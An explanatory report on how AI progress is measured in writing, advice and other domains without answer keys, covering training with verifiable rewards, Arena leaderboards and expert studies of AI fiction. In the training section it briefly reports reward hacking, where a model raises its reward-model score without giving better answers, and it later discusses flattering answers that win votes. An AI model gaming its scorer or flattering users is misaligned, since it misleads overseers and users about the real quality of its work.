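# Measuring AI progress in writing, advice and other domains without verifiable answers

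## What it means for a domain to lack verifiable answers

Some requests to large language models, the programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, have answers that a fixed procedure can check. A proof checker accepts or rejects a proof, and software passes or fails its tests. Researchers call such tasks verifiable. Fiction, persuasion, counseling, business strategy and everyday advice are non-verifiable domains because they have no such procedure. Quality in these domains is a matter of judgment, so finding out whether this year's models do better than last year's requires another method.

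In mathematics, a marker who has the answer key needs to know very little else. FrontierMath is a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) run by the research organisation Epoch AI. A typical problem takes a specialist hours and the hardest take days, but marking takes seconds. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the model submits a short Python function that returns its answer, and the grading software awards 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Mathematicians did the expert work earlier, when they wrote and vetted the problems. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, describes this as front-loading, because checking any proposed answer to a competition problem is trivial with the answer key at hand.

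The same model might also be asked to write a short story about a lighthouse keeper, or to suggest something to say to a friend whose mother died last week. Software can count the story's words and confirm that it includes a lighthouse, but it can't confirm that the ending works. The words for the friend are even harder to check, because what comforts one mourner can grate on another, and the person who asked may never learn whether they helped. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the usual automatic checkers: algebra software and proof assistants for mathematics, unit tests for code, database lookups for factual questions, and the final result for games. None of these can determine whether the story is good or the words are comforting.

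### Why marking fails

One obstacle is that a question can have many good answers. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE scored a text by the word sequences it shared with a reference text. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) notes that they miss coherence and originality, which is unsurprising because two good stories may have almost no wording in common. A question with many right answers can still be marked, though. Wei gives the example "Name a Dutch soccer player", for which a checker with a list of famous players can mark most answers correctly. Marking becomes difficult when nobody can write down what makes an answer right.

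Such open-ended requests are common. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took short English queries from a log of real chatbot conversations and had a language model, GPT-4o, sort them by whether they allowed one valid response or several. It classed 26,070 as open-ended and 8,817 as closed, so about three in four were open-ended. The share is rough because a model did the sorting and the open-ended group includes requests to explain a concept, where a checker could at least catch factual errors.

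Competent judges also differ in taste. Jiang and colleagues showed each pair of responses to 25 people and asked which was better. To describe the split they used entropy, a number that rises as the votes spread more evenly over the possible verdicts, and on average it was high. Adding raters helps against carelessness, but it does nothing about a real division of taste: an average over 25 people can hide two camps who each know exactly what they like. (The paper's headline claim, that different models give much the same answers, is in dispute. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that it lacks proper baselines. Their objections concern the sameness of the outputs and leave the raters' disagreement alone.)

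Some answers are also hard to verify because testing them takes a long time. Wei's example is a novel diet, "Eat only bison and broccoli", which takes a moment to propose and years to test. Strategy and personal advice have the same delay, and their results are also hard to interpret. A company that follows a plan never sees how the alternative would have turned out, so even a good result may have been luck.

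Domains combine these obstacles differently, and the combination determines which remedies could work. A company's directors may agree on what a successful strategy would look like but have to wait to see whether theirs succeeds. Waiting does not help with a short story, because its readers already have all the evidence and still disagree.

### Measuring without an answer key

Social scientists have long had to measure things that no procedure can settle, and the term "construct" comes from their work. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats a model's capability as a construct, a quantity that, unlike a person's height, nobody can observe directly. A test score is only an indicator of that quantity, and it can contain errors caused by the item (a confusingly worded question) or the occasion (a tired participant).

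*Reliability* is how consistently a measure gives the same result when repeated. An editor who gives the same story 8 out of 10 on Monday and 5 on Friday is unreliable. *Validity* is how well a measure captures the quality it is meant to capture. Word count is perfectly reliable but has almost no validity as a measure of how good a story is. *Inter-rater agreement* is how often two raters give the same verdict on the same item. Two editors who choose the same winner in 70 of 100 pairs of stories agree 70% of the time, compared with about 50% if they had tossed coins.

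Three tools for collecting judgments come up again and again.

- In a *pairwise comparison* a rater sees two outputs for the same request and picks the better one: a reader looks at two condolence notes and chooses the one she would rather receive.
- A *rubric* is a list of written criteria against which a grader scores an output: a business plan earns one point for naming its main competitor and another if its costs add up.
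- A *proxy test* is a measurable task that stands in for a quality nobody can measure directly: a psychologist asks for unusual uses of a brick and counts the rare ones as a sign of creativity.

A rubric, like a proxy test, often improves reliability but reduces validity. Graders with a rubric agree more because they look only at what its author thought to list, and a plan can meet every item and still be bad. Letting readers judge the whole response freely sacrifices reliability instead. *Rewarding Creativity* still calls human evaluation the gold standard for creative writing, but acknowledges that it is expensive and slow, with low agreement between evaluators.

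Verifiable tasks have validity problems too. Even when each answer can be checked, it may be unclear whether a set of correct answers demonstrates "reasoning" or "mathematical ability". *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences, found that benchmark builders often define their key concepts poorly. Non-verifiable domains also lack certainty that any particular output was right, so the main defence is to compare measures with one another. According to *Quantifying construct validity*, the classic conditions are that several measures of one quality should move together (convergent validity) and should move less closely with measures of other qualities (discriminant validity). If editors, ordinary readers and book buyers all came to prefer the same model's stories, their agreement would be stronger evidence than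 any one group's opinion.

### How a model learns, and where the check comes in

The lack of verifiable answers matters for training as well as measurement. A language model is first pretrained to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection, which for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, contained 14.8 trillion fragments. A pretrained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training, which is all the training that follows, turns the model into an assistant.

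*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on post-training, describes the recipe that was standard when ChatGPT appeared. Developers first train the model on about 10,000 examples of requests with good replies. Next they ask people to compare pairs of replies, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict which reply people would prefer. Then, in reinforcement learning, the original model writes replies, the reward model gives each one a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, because a model optimized too hard for the reward drifts into bad writing that still scores well.

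*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", or RLVR. The method keeps the existing objective from reinforcement learning from human feedback but replaces the reward model with a verification function. The reward now comes from checking the answer rather than predicting people's preferences.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the best-known account of this at scale. For a mathematics problem the model had to put its final answer in a set format, such as a box, so that software could compare it with the known result; for code, the software ran test cases. The model made 16 attempts at each question, and the training procedure scored each attempt against its group:

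advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the reasoning behind the right attempts more likely and the reasoning behind the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every attempt gets 0 and the model learns nothing from that question. Over 10,400 rounds of this training, DeepSeek's experimental model went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students.

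By the end of 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy was calling reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) the de facto new major stage of training (quoted in Willison, 2025). He attributes its success to practice. In *Verifiability*, he writes that a model can practice a task if it can start afresh, make many attempts and get an automatic reward for each. Short stories easily meet the first two conditions, but for the third a developer has to use a reward model, and DeepSeek reports that dependable ones are hard to build for writing. When DeepSeek trained on general requests, it used the preference-based reward only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because with more steps the model could begin to exploit the scorer, raising its reward without giving better answers. Verification functions have loopholes too, since code can pass a weak set of tests and still be wrong. *Aligning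 Autoresearch* (2026) adds that preferences from non-experts cannot certify expert quality, however many a developer collects.

RLVR should therefore improve mathematics and code much more than prose, and the training stages of DeepSeek-R1 offer a small test of this. The reasoning-focused stage raised the AIME mathematics score from 59.0% to 74.0%. Over the same stage, the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, which estimates how often people would prefer a model's replies, rose from 50.1 to 55.8, while the score on Arena-Hard, a similar test, fell from 77.0 to 73.2. Later stages added writing data and the reward model, and the final scores were 87.6 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 92.3 on Arena-Hard.

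The apparent gain in softer skills may partly reflect a better fit to Arena-Hard's style of judging. DeepSeek had labeled the training pairs for its reward model by giving another language model the judging prompt from Arena-Hard, so the training signal was closely related to the test that measured the gain. Mathematics is less prone to this problem because the answer key does not depend on anyone's taste.

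Wei describes the general pattern as "verifier's law," under which the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Karpathy likewise expects creative and strategic work to lag. Both may well be right about training, but the tasks that are hard to train on for this reason are usually also ones where improvement is hard to measure. Slow measured progress could therefore mean that models are improving slowly or that the measurements are missing their improvement.

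### What a measure of progress needs

Measuring progress takes more than judging how good an output is, because it involves comparing outputs made years apart. That comparison requires a scale that stays fixed over time, the same test for old and new models, and room for scores to rise above the current best. These requirements are hard to meet even in mathematics, where many answers can be verified.

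FrontierMath's hardest section, Tier 4, began with 50 problems in July 2025. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that the model Grok 4 scored 2% that month, or one of the 48 problems Epoch AI keeps private. GPT-5 Pro later set a record of 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, about fourteen months after the launch, OpenAI announced 98% for GPT-6 Astra and described the benchmark as saturated.

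The 2% and 98% scores are not quite comparable, because testing conditions varied and the test itself changed. Connection errors spoiled 8 of Grok 4's 48 attempts, and most of those counted as wrong. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 Pro by hand through a chat window with web search. In November 2025, it gave models ten times as much text to work with, but reran only some recent models. In June 2026, it corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed 7 others, so 19 of the original 50 had been changed or removed. The rise is still real, since Grok 4 had failed on the sound problems as well as the faulty ones, but the exact rate of improvement is less certain than a chart would suggest.

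At 98%, the test also has too little room left to show whether the next model is better. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) leaves more room for improvement by using 68 problems that mathematicians had not solved as of August 2026. Every model gets the same problems and a budget of $300 per problem, and GPT-6 Astra scored 3%.

Epoch AI could find its faulty problems and publish a corrected version, but writing scores can't be corrected in the same way. An editor who scored machine-written stories in 2023 and does so again in 2026 will have read a lot of AI prose in between, and may grade more harshly without noticing.

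In the months when models went from solving almost none of Tier 4 to solving almost all of it, people who use them closely reported much less progress in writing. Breunig (2025), in *December Wrap Up*, called progress on qualitative tasks "incremental, not exponential". Lambert, who had just finished his textbook, wrote in *I wrote an AI textbook*, in the newsletter Interconnects, that models had stagnated at long-form non-fiction. They may have stagnated, as the account of training would predict, or they may have improved in ways that the available measures are too coarse to detect.

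Those instruments fall into a few groups. Preference arenas are public sites where users vote between answers from two anonymous models, and the votes are converted into ratings. Professional writers, clinicians and business experts score outputs in their own fields, with or without a rubric. LLM judges are language models that score other models' outputs at a fraction of the cost of experts. Behavioral experiments test whether a text changes readers' attitudes, or whether readers can tell that a machine wrote it. Creativity tests count unusual ideas, and diversity measures assess how much outputs differ from one another. Market data show what people pay for, use and choose to read.

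## Ranking models by anonymous votes in preference arenas

The best-known preference arena is Arena, a website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later went by the name LMArena. The company behind the site publishes separate leaderboards for creative writing, coding, mathematics and other kinds of request. By 22 November 2026 its creative-writing board ranked 425 entries from 1,508,322 votes, according to Arena (2026). (An entry is one model at one setting, so a model that can reason for longer or shorter may appear more than once.)

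No panel of editors could read as many responses as Arena's voters do. Arena also applies much the same procedure to writing and mathematics year after year, so it is the obvious place to compare their rates of progress.

### From a vote to a rating

Suppose a visitor asks for a short story about a lighthouse keeper. Two models each write one, and she can vote for either story, declare a tie or call both bad. The site reveals which models wrote them only after she votes. A classifier labels her request as creative writing, so her vote counts on both the creative writing and overall leaderboards. In the 2025 sample analyzed in LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, creative writing made up 11.65% of requests and mathematics 6.94%.

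According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena excludes about 10% of votes from its ratings because too many people had sent the same prompt, and just under 4% because the user was trying to find out which model was answering. Since September 2025 it has also excluded users whose votes look arbitrary. It gives less weight to pairings that occur very often.

The remaining votes go into the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model that gives every competitor a single strength. If A's strength is a and B's is b, then

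P(A beats B) = e^a ÷ (e^a + e^b)

The fitting software looks for the strengths, across all models at once, that make the votes people actually cast most probable. A tie counts as half a win for each side. Arena then converts the strengths to a scale familiar from chess, on which a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. If d is A's rating minus B's, the formula becomes

P = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

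The formula uses only d, the difference between two models' ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave every predicted win rate unchanged. A rating of 1,525 can therefore be interpreted only relative to other ratings on the same board. Ratings from different boards aren't comparable, because each board is fitted separately. The best model on Arena's board for software and IT requests was rated 1,549 that same day, but this doesn't mean that models are 24 points better at IT than at fiction.

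Point differences within a board add up. If A leads B by 41 points and B leads C by 100, then A leads C by 141 and should win 69% of their matchups, even if no voter has compared the two directly. This lets Arena compare models released years apart. It assumes that preferences are consistent across pairs, but voters could prefer A to B and B to C and still prefer C to A.

### What a year of progress looks like

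Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the November creative-writing board with 1,525 points. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had joined the site a year earlier, was 14th with 1,484. The 41-point gap gives the newer model an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−41/400)), or about 0.56. Voters should therefore prefer its writing about 56% of the time, counting ties as half-wins, compared with 50% if the two models had equal ratings.

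A win rate reflects both how much better the writing is and how many people agree that it's better, so 56% after a year's work doesn't necessarily mean the writing improved only a little. If 12 voters in 100 always recognized the better story and the other 88 guessed, the better story would win 56% of the time. The result could also be 56% if every voter dimly perceived a slight edge.

The 41-point gap is probably real. On Arena's creative-writing board of 3 March 2026, the top model had 1,487 points with a margin of error of 18, from 1,144 votes, and the runner-up had 1,484 with a margin of 9, from 5,602 votes. With margins like those, the true gap could be anything from about 21 to 61 points, or a win rate between 53% and 59%. The lead for first place is less certain. Fable 5.2 led Gemini 4 Argon by 4 points on 22 November, which predicts a win rate of 50.6%. On Arena's board of 20 November,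 the lead had been 9 points.

The treatment of ties also affects the gaps between models' scores. Judging by the vote counts, about a quarter of votes on Arena's overall text board are ties. With ties counted, the leader has 1,526 points, 29 more than a Google model lower in the top ten. In Arena's version without ties, the leader has 1,550 points and its lead over the same model is 36, about a quarter larger.

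An editor who scores AI prose can grow harsher as she reads more of it. Pairwise votes avoid this problem because an Arena voter judges two stories at the same time and only has to choose the better one. Her standards can rise without lowering either model's rating, as long as they rise equally for both stories.

A rating describes a model's standing only within a particular pool of opponents, voters and requests. *Arena AI Model ELO History*, a privately built chart of Arena's ratings, tracks each company's best model and treats a decline between releases as a sign that the company has quietly degraded it. Degradation is possible, but a rating can also fall when new rivals are strong where the old model was weak, when visitors start asking for different things, or when Arena changes its filters.

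### Ranks that run against the calendar

Some of OpenAI's models rank in nearly the reverse of the order one would expect. On the November creative-writing board, GPT-4.5, from February 2025, is 71st, ahead of its successors GPT-5.1 (High) at 83rd, GPT-5.2 (High) at 145th and GPT-5 (High) at 163rd. "High" refers to the amount of reasoning the model does before it answers. GPT-5 (High) is only two places above a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024. OpenAI has no model in the top fifteen, although GPT-6 Astra joined the text leaderboard in September.

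Ranks exaggerate these differences because the middle of the board is crowded. On the March board, the 20th model had 1,431 points and the 80th had 1,370, a 61-point gap that corresponds to a 59% win rate for the higher-ranked model. Near the top, some older models lead newer ones by margins too small to be meaningful. For example, Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, leads Fable 5.1, from September, by 6 points.

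The GPT-4.5 result is harder to dismiss because it doesn't carry over to mathematics. On Arena's mathematics board of October 2026, GPT-4.5 ranks only 151st, behind GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. If voters just liked GPT-4.5's manner, it should have done well there too. The pattern fits the view that reinforcement learning on checkable answers improves models' mathematics more than their prose. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has conceded that GPT-5.2's writing suffered.

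The comparison is weakened, though, because OpenAI removed GPT-4.5 from its API in the summer of 2025, at about the time GPT-5 arrived, so voters can rarely, if ever, have compared the two directly. Their relative ranking depends largely on how each did against the same other models. The decline also concerns only OpenAI's models, while Anthropic's and Google's kept climbing on the same leaderboard.

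### Length, formatting and flattery

Voters in a hurry may reward an answer for looking thorough. A longer reply with headings, bold type and lists can win without better content, and a developer who notices this can train a model to write that way. Arena's remedy, which it calls style control, adds terms for these features to the Bradley-Terry fit:

log-odds that A wins = (a − b) + g₁ × (difference in length) + g₂ × (difference in headings) + …

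The software estimates the g's and the models' strengths together from the votes. If the longer answer wins 57% of the time between equally good models, that preference is worth about 49 points, which is more than the gap between Fable 5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The extra terms attribute those points to length rather than to the skill of a habitually wordy model, so the rating estimates how the model would do against an opponent that wrote at the same length in the same format.

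The correction can change the order at the top. A preview of xAI's Grok 3 ranks first without style control and third with it in an early 2025 copy of the leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Arena has since released its leaderboard history, with and without the correction for several boards, so anyone can check how much it changes the rankings.

Arena has used the same technique on other biases. In March 2026 it began turning a tenth of its one-model chats into battles partway through. Arena found that voters in these battles favored the answer on the left and favored models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat, so it added a term for each bias.

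Style control is less reliable for creative writing, because length and layout are part of a poem, whereas they only affect how a factual answer is presented. If the better of two models writes longer stories because it develops its characters, the regression may attribute some of the effect of its skill to length. Style control also doesn't adjust for features that nobody listed, such as a fondness for grand closing lines.

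Flattery is one of the harder features to list. Software can count headings, but someone has to decide when warmth toward the user becomes excessive, and warmth may be the purpose of a letter to a grieving friend. Arena has tried a version of the method called sentiment control, after noticing that recent models sounded more emotionally expressive than earlier ones. It can separate an answer's emotional tone from the rest of its appeal, but it can't show whether a user who enjoyed hearing that her business plan was brilliant got good advice.

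### Private variants and the Llama 4 episode

In April 2025, an unreleased experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick appeared in second place on the overall leaderboard. The site's operators wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and they announced changes to their rules (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The public version has done much worse, ranking 237th on the November 2026 writing board, where versions of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 from the same spring rank 92nd and 135th.

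Voters preferred the experimental version's answers without knowing which model had written them, so it was better by the arena's own criterion. The episode casts doubt on that criterion, because it suggests that a developer can win many more votes with a model it then chooses not to release.

Later that month, researchers published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an audit of 2 million battles. They found that a few large companies could test many private variants and publish only the best score, and they counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4. Publishing only the best score inflates it even when the variants are equally good. If 27 identical models each had a margin of error of 18 points, the highest rating would on average be about 18 points too high by chance alone.

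The audit also criticized the uneven distribution of battle data. It estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data, while 83 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) together received about 30%. Companies that receive more of this data learn more about what visitors ask and like, and can train on it. The researchers reported that such data could improve a model's results on Arena-Hard, the automated test built from the site's prompts, by up to 112% in relative terms.

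Arena disputed much of this. It replied that any developer could submit variants, that its policy on testing before release was public, and that fresh votes after release correct a lucky score. It also objected that Arena-Hard uses a language model as its judge, so the 112% figure did not measure human votes. This last objection seems right, and it makes the size of the advantage uncertain. Fresh votes do correct for luck, and since September 2025 Arena has marked the scores of privately tested models as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. But variants also differ in real ways, so a company that tests 27 and releases the one voters like best has fitted its model to Arena's voters, and more votes from the same people will not reveal that.

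### Who votes, and on what

Arena's voters are self-selected and write their own requests. This keeps developers from memorizing the test, but the voters are not a representative sample of readers, let alone of people who need counseling or a business strategy. The mix of requests also changes over time. Arena (2025) reports that the shares of hard prompts and coding grew while the share of creative writing fell. Battles drawn from ordinary chats, which began to count toward the ratings in May 2026, have longer queries and more coding.

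The format also favors short work. Visitors can compare two limericks in a minute, but few will read two novels before voting, so a model that can sustain a plot for 300 pages gets almost no credit for it. Visitors also vote on plans and advice long before anyone has tried them. Even when a story is short, professional writers may want different things from it than these visitors do.

Arena keeps its old votes, so it can apply new rules to them. When it tightened its definition of a coding request in October 2025, it also relabeled past battles. Old and new models on a single 2026 leaderboard are therefore rated by the same procedure, but ratings copied from the site in 2024 may have come from a different one.

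### Writing against coding and mathematics

The average rating of the top five models on the overall text board rose from a little over 1,000 in May 2023 to nearly 1,500 by early 2026, according to Arena. That average covers every kind of request. Ratings on different boards aren't comparable, so comparing progress between domains requires a fixed starting point on each board. Two models that Meta released in April 2024, the small Llama 3 8B and the larger Llama 3 70B, can serve as starting points.

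| Board | Starting point | Best rating | Gap | Implied win rate (tie = half a win) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing, March 2026 | Llama 3 8B, 1,197 | 1,487 | 290 | 84% |
| Coding, May 2026 | Llama 3 8B, 1,251 | 1,563 | 312 | 86% |
| Creative writing, November 2026 | Llama 3 70B, 1,255 | 1,525 | 270 | 83% |
| Mathematics, October 2026 | Llama 3 70B, 1,258 | 1,529 | 271 | 83% |

On these figures, the best models lead the models of spring 2024 by about as much in writing as in coding or mathematics. The lead is 22 points larger in coding, but this may be because the coding figures come from Arena's board of 14 May, ten weeks after the March writing board. The best writing rating rose by 38 points between March and November. The November row uses Llama 3 70B's rating from March, on the assumption that it had hardly changed. The leader in mathematics has only 273 votes and a margin of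 error of 34 points, though the next two models are within 3 points of it. Measuring from a stronger model gives a similar result. Claude 3 Opus, one of the best models in spring 2024, trails the leader by 237 points in writing and 217 in mathematics.

Arena, the closest thing to a single measure for all three domains, shows no sign that writing has lagged. This is weak evidence that writing has kept pace, because Arena shows only a modest preference for newer models in mathematics, where an independent test shows a large improvement. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models of mid-2025, has 1,439 points on the mathematics board, 90 fewer than the leader of October 2026, which gives the leader an implied win rate of 63%. Over roughly the same period, models went from failing nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest problems to solving nearly all of them.

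This is probably because few visitors ask about research problems, and few could tell a correct answer to such a problem from a confident mistake. On easier questions both models are right, and voters call a tie or pick the clearer explanation. Voters' errors shrink the gaps between models further. The mathematics board may therefore measure much of what the writing board does, such as clarity, tone and attention to the request. Writing scores have also risen by a similar amount since mid-2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 1,449 points on the March writing board, 76 below November's leader.

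Equal gaps in points are therefore poor evidence of equal progress. A gap of a hundred points always means that voters choose the higher-rated model 64% of the time, but the improvement needed to win those votes can be large in one domain and small in another. In mathematics, an answer key shows what voters missed, but short stories have no answer key, so the 76 points could reflect a small improvement or a large one that most voters failed to notice.

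## Ratings of creative writing by professional writers and editors

Arena's voters may miss much of what separates a good story from a merely competent one. People who write, teach or sell fiction for a living should miss less. Psychologists relied on such judges long before language models could write stories, and their standard procedure is the Consensual Assessment Technique, which Teresa Amabile set out in 1982. *DesignTaste* (2026), a benchmark for AI-generated visual design, describes the technique as independent judgment by people who know the field.

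A researcher asks a group of people to make the same kind of thing, such as a poem on a set theme. Several experienced poets then rate all the poems without conferring or being given a rubric. The researcher averages their ratings and checks how closely they agree. Since the poets had no rubric, any agreement must come from the poems themselves or from standards the poets already shared.

The averaging matters because a single judge is unreliable. If the ratings of any two judges have a correlation of r (0 means no relation, 1 a perfect one), then the average of k judges has

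reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

When the correlation between judges' ratings (r) is 0.4, one judge's ratings have a reliability of 0.4, the average of three judges' ratings reaches 0.67 and the average of ten reaches 0.87. The Spearman-Brown formula, which gives these figures, treats every difference between judges as error that averages out as judges are added. That assumption is wrong if two good editors simply like different things.

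### Fourteen questions about a short story

Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023), in *Art or Artifice?*, used expert judges, as Amabile did, but gave them a fixed list of questions. To write the questions, they asked eight teachers, students and writers of fiction how they would assess a short story, then reduced the 126 suggestions to 14 yes-or-no tests. They grouped the tests under fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration, the four headings of an older psychological test, the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking. A story's score on the resulting Torrance Test of Creative Writing is the number of tests it passes.

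The human entries were 12 short stories from *The New Yorker*, by writers including Haruki Murakami and Annie Ernaux. GPT-4 reduced each one to a one-sentence plot, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each wrote a new story from that sentence. The models' drafts tended to be too short, so the researchers had the models expand them to within 200 words of the original. Ten new experts (creative-writing teachers, literary agents and writers with a Master of Fine Arts degree) then read the stories in shuffled groups of four, without being told who or what had written them. Three experts applied all 14 tests to each story.

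| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1.3 | *New Yorker* | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ending feels earned | 8.3% | 19.4% | 33.3% | 91.7% | 0.48 |
| The story avoids clichés | 2.8% | 44.4% | 19.4% | 91.7% | 0.40 |
| The form is original | 2.8% | 8.3% | 0.0% | 63.9% | 0.41 |
| The story has a subtext | 2.8% | 11.1% | 5.6% | 88.9% | 0.66 |
| The senses make the world believable | 16.7% | 41.7% | 58.3% | 94.4% | 0.33 |
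| Average of all 14 tests | 8.7% | 27.9% | 30.0% | 84.7% | 0.41 |

A typical *New Yorker* story passed about 12 of the 14 tests. A typical story by GPT-4 or Claude passed about four, and a typical GPT-3.5 story passed about one. When the experts ranked the four stories in each group, they put the human one first 89% of the time.

The experts' average kappa was 0.41, which is moderate agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. They agreed more closely on the number of tests a story passed, with a correlation of 0.69. That correlation is partly due to large differences in quality between the stories. Almost any experienced reader would rate a Murakami story above one by GPT-3.5, and a few comparisons that easy raise the correlation. The experts could clearly detect very large differences in quality, but their ability to rank two good stories is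 less certain.

The contest also put the models at a disadvantage. They had only one sentence to work from, and padding a finished draft to a set length could itself cause the slow pacing and dragging endings that the experts criticized. The experts attributed more than 80% of the GPT stories to AI, and readers who suspect this from the first page may be less generous when they answer the 14 questions. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that their tests lean toward "highbrow" Western literary fiction. When the three models acted as judges using the same tests, their answers were unrelated to the experts' majority verdicts, with average kappas between −0.01 and 0.04.

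### Imitating fifty authors

A later experiment compared AI models with less eminent writers. For *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) recruited 28 writers, nearly all current or recent students on American MFA programs, to imitate 50 acclaimed authors. Three writers imitated each author, producing 150 passages of 200 to 450 words. For each passage, the writer received 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of what the passage should contain. Writers chose whom to imitate, had no deadline and earned $75 a passage. Three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same material as a prompt.

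For a second round, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on the complete works of 30 of the authors, one author at a time. Fine-tuning is further training that changes the model itself, whereas a prompt only gives it instructions. The researchers bought the books, cut them into excerpts and had a model summarize each excerpt. They then trained GPT-4o to reproduce the original excerpts from the summaries. The training material did not include the passage that the writers and models would have to recreate.

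The judges were the same 28 writers, who never assessed their own work, and 131 college-educated lay readers from Britain and the United States. They had to choose between one human passage and one AI passage, both unlabeled. Three experts or five lay readers judged each pair, and the majority decided.

| Share of pairs won by the AI passage | Experts | Lay readers |
|---|---|---|
| Writing quality, prompted models | 17.3% | 56.0% |
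| Writing quality, fine-tuned GPT-4o | 62.2% | 68.9% |
| Closeness to the author's style, prompted models | 28.0% | 47.3% |
| Closeness to the author's style, fine-tuned GPT-4o | 81.1% | 80.0% |

The experts preferred the human writing in 82.7% of pairs when the models worked from a prompt, but preferred the AI writing in 62.2% of pairs after fine-tuning. The change is larger for GPT-4o alone, which won 12% of its pairs when prompted. The 62.2% figure is less certain because it is based on 90 pairs. The true share could be between about 52% and 72%, even if the pairs are independent.

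This large change took little training, which Chakrabarty and Dhillon put at three to four hours for 20 novels. That is far too little to teach a model to write from scratch, so GPT-4o must already have been able to produce most of what the experts admired, even though it wrote in its usual manner when prompted. Chakrabarty and Dhillon suggest that fine-tuning removed the clichés and ornate phrasing by which experts had recognized AI prose. An expert who rates a chatbot's stories is therefore rating its default behavior, which depends on the company's post-training choices as well as the model's ability. Ability could rise for years while the default prose stays much the same, and a company could improve the prose without building a more capable model.

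Fine-tuning drew out skill the model already had, but it also taught the model things about each author that 20 excerpts could not convey, since it used on average 583 times as much text as the prompt. The human writers had only the excerpts and what they remembered from their own reading. They may also write better in their own style than in imitation of an author such as Marilynne Robinson. Both the writers and the model received a summary of the content, so the experiment tested sentences and voice over about a page, not plot or structure.

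### What lay readers notice

Lay readers clearly favored AI writing only after the models were fine-tuned. The prompted models won 56% of 150 pairs, which could be due to chance, and on style the lay readers leaned slightly toward the human passages. These figures don't support Chakrabarty and Dhillon's claim that lay readers consistently preferred AI writing.

Lay readers also rated the quality of GPT-4o's writing about the same before and after fine-tuning, and the difference was not significant. Experts preferred the other text in nearly nine pairs in ten before fine-tuning, but preferred the model's in most pairs afterward. This is direct evidence that ordinary readers can overlook a change in prose that professionals find dramatic, a possibility that Arena's narrow gaps left open. Arena has far more votes than this experiment, and a large number of votes will reveal even a faint preference,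 but it won't help if most voters are looking for something other than what professionals look for.

The readers' explanations suggest that lay readers favored smooth prose. They praised writing that "flows well" or is easy to follow, and one complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were unbearably long, although Wallace is famous for long sentences. The experts wrote more (126 words on average, against 79) and discussed the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives and particular images. But smooth prose could also appeal to experts. After learning that she had chosen AI passages, one writer said she had been "looking primarily for just readability."

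*Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas) found a similar split when the human writers were ordinary people. Sixty people and 60 models wrote stories of about five sentences using three given words, such as "stamp," "letter" and "send," and were told to avoid the obvious plot. Lay readers rated the models' stories as more creative. The experts' ratings generally agreed with automatic measures, on which the people's stories were more novel and surprising. Lay ratings tracked features such as word count, while the experts paid more attention to meaning.

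The two experts in that study were psychology graduate students with experience of creative writing, so they had much less expertise than a literary agent. They also read all 431 stories, whereas the 96 lay readers rated about 14 each. The phrase "in the heart of the" appeared 33 times in the models' stories, while no five-word phrase appeared more than twice in the stories written by people. A reader may find the phrase charming after a dozen stories but will tire of it after hundreds. Some of the experts' apparent expertise may therefore come from having read more of the stories.

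For tracking progress, the 28 writers have an advantage over the 131 lay readers because they agree with one another more. Their kappas on writing quality ranged from 0.41 to 0.67, while the lay readers' ranged from 0.07 to 0.22, which is close to chance at the lower end. A publisher might still sensibly care more about the lay readers' ratings, since lay readers buy most books.

### Whether disagreement is taste

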